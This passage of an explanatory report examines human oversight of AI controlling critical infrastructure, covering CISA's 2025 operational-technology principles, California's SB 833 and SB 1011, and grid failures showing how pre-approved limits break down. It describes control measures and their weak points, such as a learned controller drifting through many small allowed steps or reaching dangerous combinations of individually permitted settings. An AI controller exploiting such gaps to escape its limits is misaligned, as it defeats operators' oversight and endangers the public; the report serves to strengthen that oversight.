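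Nobody approved the individual actions, so the arrangement was at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale. But people wrote both sets of limits and kept the right to end it. The second set of limits mattered because it was in the local control system, where an error in the AI could not alter it.

Data-centre cooling is a favourable case for AI control because a building warms up over minutes, a wrong setting usually wastes energy before it damages anything, and conventional control is ready to take over. The distillation column at Yokkaichi is similar in most of these respects, but a high-voltage grid differs because a disturbance can cross several states in seconds.

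### The December 2025 principles

The most detailed official guidance on AI in such settings is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers the equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, and advises companies to limit AI's active control of this equipment without a human in the loop. It is firmer about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can make up plausible but false information.

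CISA asks owners to consider first whether established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, its advice includes the following:

- Test the system away from live equipment before using it.
- Send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in.
- Log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.
- Set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
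- Train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.
- Require vendors to disclose AI features and give the operator control over disabling them.

These measures give people the authority to monitor, validate and halt AI, and several of them work even if a person is slow to react. CISA acknowledges that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that changes control logic, it recommends safety thresholds, independent sensors and other triggers that bring in a person. This is less demanding than having a person approve every action, and probably more realistic.

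The guidance's weaknesses are that it is voluntary and that it leaves each company to decide how much AI control is too much. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses, which would give companies and regulators less to argue about. Clear lines are easier to enforce, but a line based on the type of software could allow dangerous uses of a simple model and forbid harmless uses of a language model.

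NERC has approached AI mainly through its existing rules on who must do what. In a March talk, Texas RE (2026), which oversees grid reliability in Texas on NERC's behalf, covered examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce their risks. NERC's strongest recent action related to AI concerns data centres' electricity use, which also matters for authority.

### California's attempts to require human approval

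In February 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833, which would have made human approval of AI actions a legal duty. It applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, including energy, water, transport and nuclear facilities. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2025), each agency would have had to ensure that a person:

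- monitors the system's operations in real time; and
- "reviews and approves any plan or action" the system proposes before it takes effect.

Legislators soon saw that this could be unworkable. An earlier version of the bill exempted existing systems if waiting for a person would destabilise them. The July 2025 version replaced this with a broader exception, which let an agency review a system's actions periodically instead if its oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". The exception was necessary, but the bill did not define "substantially disruptive" or require anyone outside the agency to agree. An agency short of staff could have used the exception for a slow system whose actions people had plenty of time to check.

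The bill's scope was also uncertain. The Assembly committee's analysis used CAISO as an example, but CAISO is a nonprofit corporation, and the bill covered only state agencies. The bill did not cover privately owned utilities.

The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations then estimated in *SB 833* (2025) that the bill could cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year. The state's emergency services office alone expected to need six more staff and $4.6 million in the first year. The bill stalled when the committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

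DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that McNerney had meanwhile tried again with SB 1011, a bill on electricity and gas companies. The first version would have required a person to approve every output of a high-risk automated system and banned such systems from acting independently. Companies would also have had to run each system in test mode for 18 months.

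The Senate energy committee's staff pointed out that this would cover non-AI equipment that protects people by acting immediately. Automatic reclosers cut the power when they detect a fault on a line, then restore it if the fault has gone. Automatic valves can shut off gas during an earthquake. If a company had to wait for someone to approve each closure, gas could keep escaping from a broken pipe.

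Legislators amended the bill in April to focus on AI models and the quality of human review. Reviewers would have needed relevant expertise, enough time and information, and authority to reject the AI's output without repercussions. The bill would also have barred their employers from setting targets or designing work in ways that made rejection impractical. These conditions resemble Utah's draft definition of meaningful review in medicine. The May version, in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), dropped the conditions and left the state's utilities regulator to write the requirements by 2028, but kept a rule that companies employ enough people for meaningful review. On 28 May the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request.

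### Approving limits instead of actions

Much of the grid has to act too quickly for a person to approve every action. A relay and circuit breaker have to disconnect a short-circuited line in about a tenth of a second, before a person could read the alarm. Slower automatic control can still send too many instructions for a person to check. If a system adjusts power stations every four seconds, it sends 900 sets of instructions an hour, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need two and a half hours to check them.

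People usually approve limits in advance and let the machine act within them. Californian utilities do this with reclosers, which cut power to a line when there is a fault and then restore it automatically. Restoring power to a damaged line can start a fire in dry grass, so the utilities switch off automatic reclosing in risky areas during the fire season. The reclosers still cut the power instantly, but someone has to inspect the line before restoring power.

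A limit is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Engineers rate each power line for the current it can safely carry, because a heavily loaded line heats up and sags. The first of the three Ohio lines to fail in 2003 was carrying less than half of its rated load. The rating was based on the assumption that the ground beneath was clear, but FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. An AI controller that kept every line within its rating would have relied on the same false assumption. Whoever approves a limit therefore needs to know which facts it depends on, and someone has to keep checking them.

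Limits on individual machines can also fail when many machines act together. On 10 July 2024 a faulty line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage disturbances in under 90 seconds. Many data centres there had protective equipment that switched to backup power after three disturbances in a minute, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once. The equipment protected each data centre's computers as its engineers intended. If 60 sites each drop 25 megawatts, no single site looks dangerous, but together they suddenly leave the grid with a surplus equal to the output of a large power station. NERC (2026) has analysed many such events since 2022 and found that planning studies had not predicted them.

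Spain and Portugal suffered a worse failure of this kind on 28 April 2025. The voltage rose too high, power stations disconnected to protect their equipment, and the voltage rose further. The Spanish government's inquiry found that some had disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. Automatic relays then cut off customers because the frequency was falling, but cutting demand also tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high. The grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large disconnection. Operators could not have approved or corrected these actions one at a time, so they needed better limits that had been tested together beforehand.

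AI that learns from data makes such testing harder. A relay may respond to one or two measurements, but a learned controller can adjust many settings at once, each within its own approved range. Ten settings with five possible values each have nearly 10 million combinations, and some may be dangerous even though every individual setting is allowed. Small changes can also add up. A controller allowed to change a pump's speed by 2 percentage points every five minutes can change it by 24 points in an hour. Engineers can reduce both problems by also limiting results, such as pressure or temperature, and measuring them with sensors that the AI does not control.

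An AI controller that reaches its limits must also hand control to something else. At Google's data centres, the fallback was a set of conventional rules, which needed no one's immediate attention. A human operator may have to take over in the most difficult conditions of the year, and CISA shares Bainbridge's worry that operators will be out of practice. A company that relies on operators as its fallback should therefore test whether they can take over in the conditions where the AI is likely to reach its limits.
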